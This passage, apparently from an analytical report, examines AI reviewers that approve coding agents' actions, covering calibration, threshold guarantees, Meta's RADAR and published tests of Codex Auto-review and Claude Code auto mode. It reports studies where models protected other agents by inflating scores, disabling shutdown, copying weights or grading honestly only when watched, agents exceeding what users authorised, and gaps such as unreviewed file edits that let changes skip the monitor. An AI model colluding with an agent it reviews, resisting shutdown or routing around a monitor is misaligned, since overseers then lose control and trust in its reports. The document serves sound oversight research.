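The reviewer also has a different job from the agent. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to complete the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. Their reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. The reviewer of the "exports-old" entry likewise has no ordering system to restart, so even a copy of the agent might judge the deletion differently. Separate instructions wouldn't necessarily remove an aim that training had given both models,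 but they do leave the reviewer without the agent's most obvious reason to break the rule.

The strongest objection is that no published experiment appears to show an agent deliberately coordinating with the reviewer assigned to it. In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* described most research on AI collusion as speculative or limited to simple settings. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a later test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated business, proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its coordination had worked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents helped one another in a real attack, which a later section covers. In both cases, the agents coordinated with others doing similar work, not with a reviewer.

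Successful concealment would be hard to observe, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring. In 2026, however, several research teams built situations that gave a reviewer a reason to protect an agent.

### Experiments on models that shield others

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the best-known of these experiments, by Potter and colleagues at two University of California campuses. In a fictional company, a model had to assess another agent's work or manage the server that stored that agent's weights. If the model did its job properly, the other agent would be shut down. In one scenario, the model scored 20 of the agent's answers, which the researchers had designed to fail.

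All seven models that Kahn counts protected the agent at significant rates, although nobody told them to. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the agent. That figure measures tampering with a setting, so it doesn't estimate how often a reviewer would clear a bad log entry. Some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching but inflated scores when they thought nobody was, a difference that honest mistakes can't explain.

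Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, openly refused to complete tasks that would shut the other agent down, and argued that the agent deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much less dangerous in an exception log because a person would learn that the entry still needed a decision.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five models, confirmed the direction of these effects but not their size. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues repeated their own test of Gemini 3 Flash, their results also differed from the published ones.

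The replication then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, protection of the human didn't differ significantly from protection of the AI, which makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation. The models may have been reluctant to seriously harm whoever they were assessing, although the experiment didn't test their motives.

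Both studies used a very artificial situation. The model learned that an honest assessment would end the other agent's existence. It often also read a record of how well the two had worked together, and it protected the other agent more when the trust score in that record was higher. Rejecting the "exports-old" entry would more likely lead to a tighter rule or a restored backup than to the agent's shutdown. Potter and colleagues ran one scenario in software that companies use, where Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights, but the shutdown was still invented.

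Not every model shields others. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* gave four models decisions about shutting down themselves or another model. Some worked around the shutdown, some openly refused and some fully complied. The mere presence of another model raised GPT-4o's rate of self-protection from 1% to 43%. This suggests that such behaviour depends heavily on the situation, but the result measures self-protection, not how fairly GPT-4o would review another agent.

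A smaller change in wording can also affect a judge. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open models judge whether 1,520 fixed answers were safe. When the prompt included a sentence about what the scores would mean for the model that wrote the answers, the judges marked between 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points fewer answers as unsafe, on average, on the two safety datasets. The largest drop in those datasets was from 33.1% to 23.3%, for one judge reading borderline harmful answers.

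That largest drop came when high scores would lead to wide deployment, not when low scores would lead to shutdown. On average, the threat of permanent shutdown had a slightly smaller effect than the other two consequences, retraining and deployment. A judge trying to save another model should react most strongly to shutdown, so these results look more like general leniency when the stakes are high. This situation is less elaborate than the shutdown scenarios, but it still requires a company to tell its reviewer what a verdict would mean for the agent, which the company has no need to do.

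These studies also suggest that reading a reviewer's reasoning might expose deliberate protection but miss a slight leniency. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 reasoning texts from one judge for any mention of the consequences and found none. In the replication, by contrast, Kimi K2.5's reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and justified the action in 99% of the runs where it misbehaved.

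Models sometimes report misconduct without being asked to review anything. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned a teammate's admitted cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, depending on the model and condition. The other models did so in 0% to 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message containing the admission, and the others may have considered the teammate's work irrelevant to their own reports, so their silence wasn't necessarily an attempt to shield the teammate. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the team chat barely changed the overall reporting rate, which was 31% with the warning and 29% without it.

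The scripted confession makes this experiment artificial too, since a cheating agent may not admit what it has done. But the large differences between models suggest that a company should test how a candidate reviewer handles another agent's misconduct, as well as how accurately it reads rules.

### A scheming agent doesn't need an accomplice

Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review, OpenAI's reviewer, "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming". An agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer wouldn't see it. They recommend additional checks, including monitoring the agent's reasoning.

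Both problems remain even if the reviewer is completely honest, so a company worried about scheming would gain more from records the agent can't write or alter than from trying to prove its reviewer is loyal.

### What the ordinary safeguards address

Using a reviewer from a different developer mainly reduces the risk of concealment based on shared weights or training. It's less effective against shared mistakes, because leading models from different developers make many of the same ones. *OSReward* (2026), a study of models that judge agents' work on computers, found that the main weakness of every family of judges was accepting incomplete tasks as successes.

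Using a reviewer model from a different developer may not reduce leniency much either. If models protect human employees about as much as they protect other agents, they may well protect agents from other companies too. A more direct approach would be to withhold the agent's name, its history with the reviewer, and the consequences it might face.

Test entries with known answers are most useful for finding mistakes the agent and reviewer share, especially if the entries come from the agent's own past errors. They can also reveal whether the reviewer is lenient toward the agent if the company submits the same entry with and without the agent's name and history.

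Test entries provide much weaker evidence about concealment. A reviewer that behaves honestly only when it suspects it is being tested could pass every test it recognises. The company can make test entries harder to recognise by putting them in the normal queue and making them look like the other entries, but it can't be sure the reviewer won't notice them.

Human sampling can find misses from all three causes if people check the entries against independent records instead of relying on the reviewer's account. It usually won't show which cause was responsible, so the company would still need the tests in the table. It can also easily miss rare collusion. If an agent and a reviewer had concealed five violations among 10,000 cleared entries, a random sample of 300 would have about a 14% chance of including any of them. Auditing by potential harm, as described earlier, would make the worst cases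 easier to find if neither model can predict which entries people will choose.

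## Tests of model confidence and of how rules are worded

The threshold formula works only if the reviewer's stated probabilities are roughly right. They often aren't, usually because models are too sure of themselves.

### How overconfident model judges are

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers group the model's judgments by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 20 percentage points.

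*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured the error in 14 models' confidence on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. The error ranged from 12 points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for the small model Mistral-Nemo, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 18 and GPT-4o at 39. Asking GPT-4o each question ten times and using the share of votes as its confidence raised its error to 47. That fits Li and Hai's finding that a model's repeated votes hardly vary, since a model that keeps making the same mistake looks certain.

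Newer models can do much better. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 18 models on tasks that included deciding whether a document supports a claim, which resembles checking an agent's stated facts against records. In one prompt, Hsiao warned the model that it had been overconfident before and told it to argue for both answers before deciding. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's error from 8.9 points to 3.8. Newer models kept their accuracy under this prompt, while an older group that included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lost some.

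A company still has to test the model it plans to use. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which used 200 multiple-choice questions, found that newer models were not always better calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A model reviewing a log of mostly routine entries could therefore look well calibrated overall and still be much too confident about the few that depend on a disputed clause.

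Even an error of 3.8 points is much larger than the 0.2% threshold worked out earlier for attentive people. The error is an average over the whole range, so it may be smaller near zero. But a reviewer that answers in whole percentages can't express a 0.2% chance.

The company can avoid this problem by using the scores only to rank entries. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a model that controlled an agent had a calibration error of 13 points, but its doubtful cases mostly had the lower scores, and 250 of the 251 decisions it made without escalating were valid. People can then label a sample of entries to find out how often the reviewer is wrong above any given score.

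### Confidence from simulated annotators

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turned this idea into a guarantee meant to limit how often a judge's choice differed from the one most people made. Their judges chose the better of two summaries or chatbot answers.

They first needed a score that ranked cases well. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence had a calibration error of about 22 points and barely distinguished the model's right choices from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.55).

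The replacement method, Simulated Annotators, shows the model five past choices by one person and has it predict how that person would judge the new pair. It repeats this for five people and averages the resulting probabilities. When the simulated people disagree, the average falls towards 50%. The method reduced the calibration error to 9.5 points and raised the AUROC to 0.72.

Most of that improvement probably came from varying the examples, which seems to expose much of the model's uncertainty, rather than from imitating people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the people's choices with random ones, the error was still only 11.3 points and the AUROC 0.71. If that holds for exception logs, a company could show its reviewer several different sets of past entries and treat changing verdicts as a sign of doubt, without needing a long record of each person's decisions.

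### From a labelled sample to a guarantee

Let c(x) be the judge's confidence on case x, and let the judge decide only when c(x) is at least a threshold t. The company chooses a tolerable disagreement rate α and a tolerable chance δ that the guarantee fails. It wants a t for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(judge agrees with people | c(x) ≥ t) ≥ 1 − α

People first label a random sample of cases. The company then takes a strict threshold, counts the n cases in the sample that reach it, and counts the k cases among them where the judge disagrees with the label. The observed rate k/n could be low by luck, so the company calculates an upper limit, which is the highest true rate R that satisfies

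P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

In words, if the true rate were any higher than R, so few disagreements would turn up less than δ of the time. If the limit is at or below α, the threshold passes and the company tries a lower one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. Here is an invented example in which α and δ are both 10%:

| Threshold t | Cases decided | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
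|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 250 | 20 | 8% | 10.7% |

The company would use 0.90. At 0.85 the observed rate is below 10%, but the true rate might not be.

The fixed order matters because, if the company tried many thresholds and picked whichever looked best, one might pass by chance. When it works downwards and stops at the first failure, it can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

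Jung and colleagues extended the procedure to a chain of judges. The cheap Mistral-7B judged first, GPT-3.5 took the cases that Mistral-7B was unsure about, and GPT-4-turbo took the rest. They set each judge's threshold using only the labelled cases that the earlier judges had declined, and divided δ equally among the three. A chain helps less if the stronger judge makes the same mistakes as the weaker one. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that small decision models and larger model judges err on the same items.

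### How many cases the judges could decide

On summaries, with 500 labelled cases and a target of 90% agreement, the chain decided 56% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, it decided 63% and again met the target in 91% of the splits. GPT-4-turbo never met either target when it had to decide every case.

Two simpler methods did much worse. Using GPT-4-turbo's confidence without adjustment met the summary target in only 42% of the splits. Setting the confidence threshold by the observed disagreement rate, without the upper limit, met it in 48%.

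People also disagreed more about the cases that the judges left undecided. On the chatbot answers, an average of 82% of human annotators agreed with the majority on undecided cases, compared with 90% on decided ones. If exception logs are similar, one person's ruling is less reliable on an escalated entry than on an ordinary one, and the company might want a second opinion on escalated entries where a mistake would be serious.

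Agreement is too easy to achieve in a log of mostly justified entries, so a company would need the guarantee to limit the share of *cleared* entries that are unjustified instead. This requires far more labels. With δ at 10%, lowering the upper limit to 0.2% would take about 1,150 labelled entries above the threshold with no misses.

The labels also have to come from people who actually checked. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) points out that developers often tune thresholds on user approvals, which measure complacency more than correctness. If a company labelled its sample with the decisions of hurried approvers, the guarantee would cover only how well the reviewer agrees with them, not whether it is correct.

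An average limit also does not rule out confident mistakes. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a small model decided 67% of cases, and 86% of those decisions matched reference labels supplied by larger models. But it misjudged the severity of one security incident with a confidence of 1.0, so no threshold would have escalated that case. The researchers also adjusted the confidence scores and chose the threshold on the same 1,000 decisions. As a result, the adjustment pushed its own training errors below the threshold and made the remaining decisions look better than they were. A company should use separate samples for the two steps.

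### When new entries differ from the sample

The guarantee assumes that new cases are statistically indistinguishable from the labelled ones. Agents that change what they write in response to review break this assumption.

Suppose the company labels 1,000 entries, 40 of them unjustified. Its threshold clears 900 entries, 4 of them unjustified (0.4%). The agents then learn from rejected entries, through training or saved notes, that the reviewer scores declarations as safer when they name the affected service and quote the clause. They start writing every declaration that way, and half of the 36 unjustified entries that the reviewer used to escalate now score as safe. The same threshold now clears 918 entries, 22 of them unjustified (2.4%), so the error rate measured on the labeled sample no longer holds.

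This could happen without the agents intending to deceive anyone. The company might even welcome the change, because escalations would fall from 100 to 82 and the declarations would look more complete.

No study cited here tested agents that adapt to a reviewer, but several tested other changes. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applied them to answers from others. The guarantee held at every target, although at the 85% target the chain decided only 55% of cases instead of 63%. This is reassuring if the company replaces its agent with a similar one, but less so if the agent adapts, because the new chatbots hadn't learned anything about the judges.

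Fixed thresholds did fail when the data changed more. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) studied models that extract information from text or answer trivia questions. When the test data came after the labelled data in time or document order, a fixed threshold exceeded its error limit in 15 of 25 set-ups, while a method that kept adjusting the threshold exceeded the limit in one. On a different dataset, both methods failed in 14 of 16 runs because the models were wrong so often that no useful threshold could meet the limit.

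*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) comes closest to testing an adapting agent. It arranged medical and mathematical questions in deliberately unfavourable orders. A fixed threshold broke its limit in 14 of the 16 orders. The study's own method never did, but in 9 of the 16 it stayed within the limit by declining to answer any questions. For an exception log, that would mean sending every entry to a person.

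*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends watching for drift and recalculating the threshold when the drift becomes too large. Recalculating takes little work, but the company would need people to label recent entries each time. The company could reduce the drift itself by keeping the reviewer's scores and reasons from the agents, though people may want agents to learn from correct rejections.

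### Adding examples to the rules

A reviewer's scores also depend on how clearly the rule defines what it covers. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested this on 2,643 synthetic coding-agent tool calls labelled against 28 rules. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells a product built on these rules and used the study to help choose its models.

Most of the models were decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing text. In one condition, the models read a one-sentence definition of each rule, such as the rule on permanently deleting data. In the other, they also read examples of what the rule covered and counterexamples of what it didn't. The main comparison included 23 models and the 23 rules that trigger a block or a question to the user, on 1,108 calls that Beno had held back for testing.

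The examples and counterexamples raised every model's recall, the share of rule violations it detected, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. For Jev 1.14, the model the company chose, recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and false alarms fell from 77 of 252 harmless actions to 12. The added text therefore made Jev better at telling violations from harmless actions.

Short definitions produced so many false alarms partly because Jev checked each action against 23 rules. It wrongly applied a given rule only about 2.5% of the time, but it wrongly applied at least one rule to 31% of harmless actions. A reviewer that checks each condition of an exception clause separately, and escalates when any seems unmet, could accumulate false alarms the same way.

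Replacing the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions changed recall by half a point or less in the ten strongest models, so those models weren't just matching words. Six weaker models lost 2 to 10 points. Three strong models did about as well when ordinary paragraphs gave the same information. On 320 calls from new scenarios, the examples improved recall for 22 of the 23 models.

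These results suggest that the company should add borderline cases to its emergency clause. It could write that the clause covers deleting cached images that a nightly job rebuilds, once the duty manager has declared an emergency. It could add that the clause doesn't cover the same deletion when the disk is nearly full but the ordering system still works, or when the system is down and nobody has declared an emergency. As another counterexample, it could state that a directory such as "exports-old" doesn't count as temporary just because its name contains "old". Past entries that people found hard to decide would be a good source of further examples, as long as the company keeps other entries back for testing.

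The agent should read the same text, which might prevent some unjustified exceptions before they reach the log. However, an agent can learn from a detailed clause what a successful declaration looks like. The conditions should therefore refer to things that appear in records, such as the manager's declaration, so that the right wording alone isn't enough. The company needs to set its threshold again after any change to the clause.

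### What the synthetic labels can't show

GPT-6 wrote the tool calls and their labels, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the calls again without seeing GPT-6's labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of labels. Both followed the same rulebook, though, and two models can share mistakes, so this agreement doesn't establish that the labels are right.

The examples also drew on that rulebook. Beno acknowledges that some "misses" with the short definitions may have been reasonable, narrower readings of a vague rule. Part of the improvement therefore came from telling the models how the labellers had interpreted the rules. That is useful to a company that wants its reviewer to follow the company's interpretation, but it doesn't show that the models became better at judging cases the rules leave open. Beno excluded calls from the scores when there was too little evidence to label them, and an exception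 log probably has many such calls.

Exception clauses permit actions, while the 23 rules in the main comparison restrict them. Four other rules in the study are closer to exception clauses because they permit an action only if all of it falls within their scope. The paper's main results don't include these four rules.

Violations were also far more common in the test calls than in a normal log, at 768 of 1,108. If 1% of actions were violations and Jev's error rates stayed the same, about 17% of its alerts would be real with the examples, compared with about 3% without them. False-alarm rates in real use could be quite different, because the harmless actions in the test were not sampled from actual work.

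### Meta's threshold for code changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare public example of a threshold in daily use: RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without human review. When the paper was written, RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and put about 332,000 into the company's code.

RADAR first excludes certain kinds of changes, such as changes to code covered by financial reporting rules. A model that Meta (2025) describes as a fine-tuned version of its Llama language model then scores how likely each remaining change is to cause a production incident. Next, a separate language model reads the code. It can approve a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no sign of risk. All other changes go to a person.

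The risk threshold depends on where a change came from. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if its risk score is among the lowest 5%. In one part of Meta, the figure is 20% for most AI tools and 50% for automated tasks with a good record. These tasks qualify only if they have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days, and Meta limits how many changes each can make per day. A company could similarly set a higher escalation threshold for exception clauses that agents have used properly for months.

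These thresholds are shares of all changes, so they mainly control how much work people have to do. If Meta recalculates the percentages from recent changes, half of a trusted task's changes could still qualify even after all of them had become riskier. The cost formula would instead escalate more of them.

At one point Meta relaxed a threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automation without reducing safety. Across all the changes RADAR reviewed, engineers reversed them at a third of the rate for other changes, and incidents occurred at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer problems whoever reviews them. The paper also gives no separate safety figures for before and after the threshold changed, so a moderate increase in incidents could be hidden in the total.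 (Its claim that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%" can't be right, because a reduction of 100% would already bring the time to zero.)

Meta has one advantage over a company with an exception log, which is that some of its misses come to light without an audit. A bad code change that no person reviewed can still cause an incident or force engineers to reverse it. A company with an exception log could look for similar signals by linking requests to restore deleted files to the log entries that the reviewer cleared.

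## Reviewers in use: Codex Auto-review and Claude Code auto mode

OpenAI's Auto-review and Anthropic's auto mode review a coding agent's actions before it takes them, whereas Meta's RADAR reviews code that is already written. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published error rates, and outside researchers have tested auto mode.

### How Codex reviews a request

By default, Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit files in designated folders and run local commands without approval, but can't use the network. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox, such as changing a file in another folder or contacting a website. Auto-review sends these approval requests to a separate agent instead of a person.

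The reviewer weighs what the user wanted, the security policy, the surrounding system and the action's likely effect, then approves or denies the request and gives a reason. It can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. When Trębacz and colleagues described the system in April 2026, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. In their tests, more powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user had meant.

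After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It may take a materially safer route, but otherwise it must stop and ask the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. Any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so without the second limit an agent could continue indefinitely by mixing harmless requests with forbidden ones.

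The user can override a denial, but the override covers only one retry of the denied action. The reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users lift that kind of block.

### OpenAI's figures

To measure false alarms, OpenAI checked how often the reviewer approved requests that OpenAI staff had approved in March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them, so its false-alarm rate was 0.9% if the staff were always right. But Trębacz and colleagues say that some users approve commands without fully understanding them, so a few of the denials may have been correct. The test can't reveal misses, because it counts every approved request as harmless.

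Real traffic contains few dangerous requests, so OpenAI used some synthetic ones to measure how many Auto-review misses. It caught 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent transferred data, weakened security or did something irreversible that the user hadn't intended.

The reviewer caught 99.3% of prompt injections, where hostile text in a file or web page redirects the agent, when they involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading files. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right, but it means some of the labels were doubtful, and a company with an entry like "exports-old" most needs the reviewer to judge deletions well.

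A third result, 96.1% on the MonitoringBench test, used an easier standard. The reviewer passed if it would have rejected any action in a run, so it had many chances to pass and could do so by rejecting the wrong action.

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, where nobody reviewed them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

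The seven denials are very weak evidence of how much harm the reviewer prevented. At a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, it would deny six or seven of the 720 requests even if all of them were harmless. The 713 approved requests could also have included several dangerous ones that the reviewer missed.

The user's settings also affect which actions reach the reviewer. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, and a Python command can do almost anything. Overly broad permissions leave gaps in an exception log in the same way, because an agent doesn't declare an action it already has permission to take.

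### How Claude Code reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read and search files without review. It also exempts edits to files inside the project, because people can inspect and undo them through version control. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and work that the agent delegates to another agent. Auto mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule that permits all Python commands.

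Claude Code auto mode's reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, works in up to two stages. It first answers yes or no on whether to flag the action, without writing out its reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Unflagged actions run. If it flags one, it reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

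Under its instructions, the reviewer first checks the action against more than twenty block rules, including rules on mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to shared jobs that the agent didn't create. It then looks for an exception, such as the one that allows the agent to install software packages the project already lists. Finally, it considers whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise.

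The reviewer also has to judge what a command would do, not just how it reads. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should assess the script's contents.

A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

### What the second stage gains and loses

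Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged later, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data outside the company.

| | False alarms on real calls | Misses on real overeager actions | Misses on synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
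| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage correctly flagged. It can't correct the first stage's misses, because it reviews only flagged actions.

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that somebody recognised as dangerous, and less obvious ones may be harder for a reviewer to catch too.

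Whether a company with an exception log would want the second stage depends on the share of its entries that are unjustified. The costs used earlier were 10 for a person's review and 5,000 for a miss. In a log of 10,000 entries with 100 unjustified, using only the first stage would send people about 800 more entries, at a cost of about 8,000. It would also flag about 10 more violations, which would save about 52,000 if people recognised them all and about 10,000 if they recognised one in five. If only 10 entries were unjustified, the first stage alone would flag one more violation, and the extra reviews would cost more than they saved.

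For a coding agent, the second stage is easier to justify. A false alarm usually makes the agent retry only once, but at a rate of 8.5% the retries would be constant. Even at 0.4%, false alarms add up over a long session. In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic cites the software firm Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so Gusto's figure doesn't show that the reviewer stopped anything dangerous.

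### When permission doesn't cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one example, the agent wanted to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a code project. The user had only asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, but the reviewer accepted this as consent. It also sometimes treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

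Anthropic's reviewer tended to stop checking once it had found something that looked like approval, which is the closest published parallel to misjudging an exception clause. Suppose an engineer had told the agent on the afternoon before the outage to keep the ordering system running whatever happened, or a manager had declared an emergency during a different outage the week before. Either statement looks like permission to delete "exports-old", but neither declares an emergency at 02:05. A reviewer has to establish both that someone gave permission and that the permission covers this deletion and its consequences.

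Better instructions haven't solved the problem. Under the reviewer's existing rules, a request to clean up branches (separate lines of work in a code project) doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. Anthropic tried other wordings and found none that did more good than harm. Beno's experiment, in which borderline examples improved every model, is more encouraging. But those examples came from the same rulebook as the test labels, and a company can't list in advance everything a user might say that sounds like consent.

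A company can, however, decide what counts as permission under its own exception clause. Claude Code has to infer consent from conversation, but a company could require the manager to record each emergency in a form that names the affected system and the start time. Ordinary code could then check whether a matching record exists. The reviewer would still have to judge whether an emergency declared for the ordering system covers deleting a particular directory, but it would no longer have to interpret passing remarks. Codex's override avoids ambiguity in a similar way because it applies to one specific action.

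The evidence for this pattern is limited. Anthropic doesn't say how many misses it examined, and if they were the nine or so from the set of 52, "most" could mean as few as five.

Explicit consent also changes what an agent does, which complicates testing. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) found that removing a statement of what the user had authorised raised the share of runs in which Claude Code went beyond its task from 0.0% to 17.1%. It concludes that an agent given such a statement matches its actions to the text instead of working out the limits for itself. If the company's test entries repeat the exact wording of the emergency clause, a reviewer may do well on them by matching text in the same way, and still fail on an entry that only describes the situation.

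### The April 2026 stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The researchers varied how directly the user asked, how many objects the wording could match, and whether the objects were in a low-impact or high-impact area. The requests ranged in clarity from an instruction to cancel a single named job to a remark that some stale jobs could use attention.

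Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each request once, in an isolated container with simulated tools. It tried to make 253 changes, of which 142 affected something the user hadn't authorised. The results separate the reviewer's own misses from changes it never saw:

| | Unauthorised actions | Missed | Authorised actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
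| Read by the reviewer | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Never reached the reviewer | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The actions in the last row, 36.8% of the total, were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When the agent couldn't find the expected command for deleting an object or cancelling a job, it edited the file that listed the objects or jobs. It wasn't trying to evade the reviewer. The researchers confirmed from the logs that the reviewer never ran on these edits.

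Closing this gap would help less than readers might expect from the table. If the reviewer had read the 51 unauthorised edits but missed them at the same 70% rate as the other unauthorised actions, it would still have missed about 70% overall.

More worryingly, of the actions it did read, the reviewer blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, which is no better than blocking at random. A likely reason is that permitted and forbidden objects often had nearly identical names. A user could own the job "job-dev-4812-a" but not "job-dev-4812-s", and a reviewer that sees no tool output can't look up the owner. Ji and colleagues point out that checking authorisation properly would require information about the system's state, which the design deliberately keeps from the reviewer.

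The reviewer became stricter but not more accurate when the objects were in a high-impact area. False alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while misses fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. These rates include the unreviewed edits. The reviewer also seemed to catch large batches of changes more readily than a single change to the wrong object, though differences between the tasks explain part of that result.

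Auto mode barely changed the share of tasks the agent completed safely, which was 32.8% with the reviewer and 29.7% without it. That is a difference of four tasks out of 128, with one run of each, so it could easily be chance.

### How reliable the 81% is

The labels came from two steps. For every request, a fixed rule used the ticket number, owner and area to list the objects the user had authorised. Claude Opus then read the conversation and judged which objects each action had affected and whether all of them were on the list.

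A person independently checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels lowers the miss rate only to 79.6%. However, the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would mean about 30 disputed labels. Even if all 30 were actions counted as misses that the user had in fact authorised, the miss rate would be 76%, so labelling errors of this kind don't change the conclusion.

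The choice of tasks matters more. Tasks about deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and 49 of those were edits to a file that represented cloud storage in the simulation. Editing a list in a project folder wouldn't normally delete anything from a real storage service. Without this group of tasks, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions, or 64%. The gap for file edits still applies to companies whose project files control live systems, as many configuration files do.

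The false-alarm rate is less certain than the miss rate. Under the test's rule, a remark that a stale job "could use attention" counts as permission to cancel it. Under auto mode's own stricter rules, the reviewer should block an agent that responds to "cancel my job" by picking the closest match itself. In some of the 22 false alarms, the reviewer may therefore have been following its instructions. Thirteen of the 22 came from restarting services, where the agent often retried a blocked command in smaller pieces and each piece counted separately. If fewer of the false alarms were genuine, the reviewer would look somewhat better than random, but it would still have missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it read.

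### Why 17% and 81% don't contradict each other

Anthropic's 17% counts only actions that its reviewer read, so the comparable figure from the stress test is 70%. The 81% also counts actions that the reviewer did not read, so it describes the outcome for the user, who is harmed by an unauthorised change either way.

The rest of the difference comes from the cases. Anthropic's 52 actions were accidents that happened during ordinary work and that somebody noticed. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised objects side by side. They attribute their higher rate to this harder workload and don't claim to refute Anthropic's figure.

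A reviewer's miss rate therefore depends on what share of the violations are hard to catch. If a tenth of a company's violations resembled the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the reviewer would miss about 22% of them. If half resembled the stress test, it would miss about 44%.

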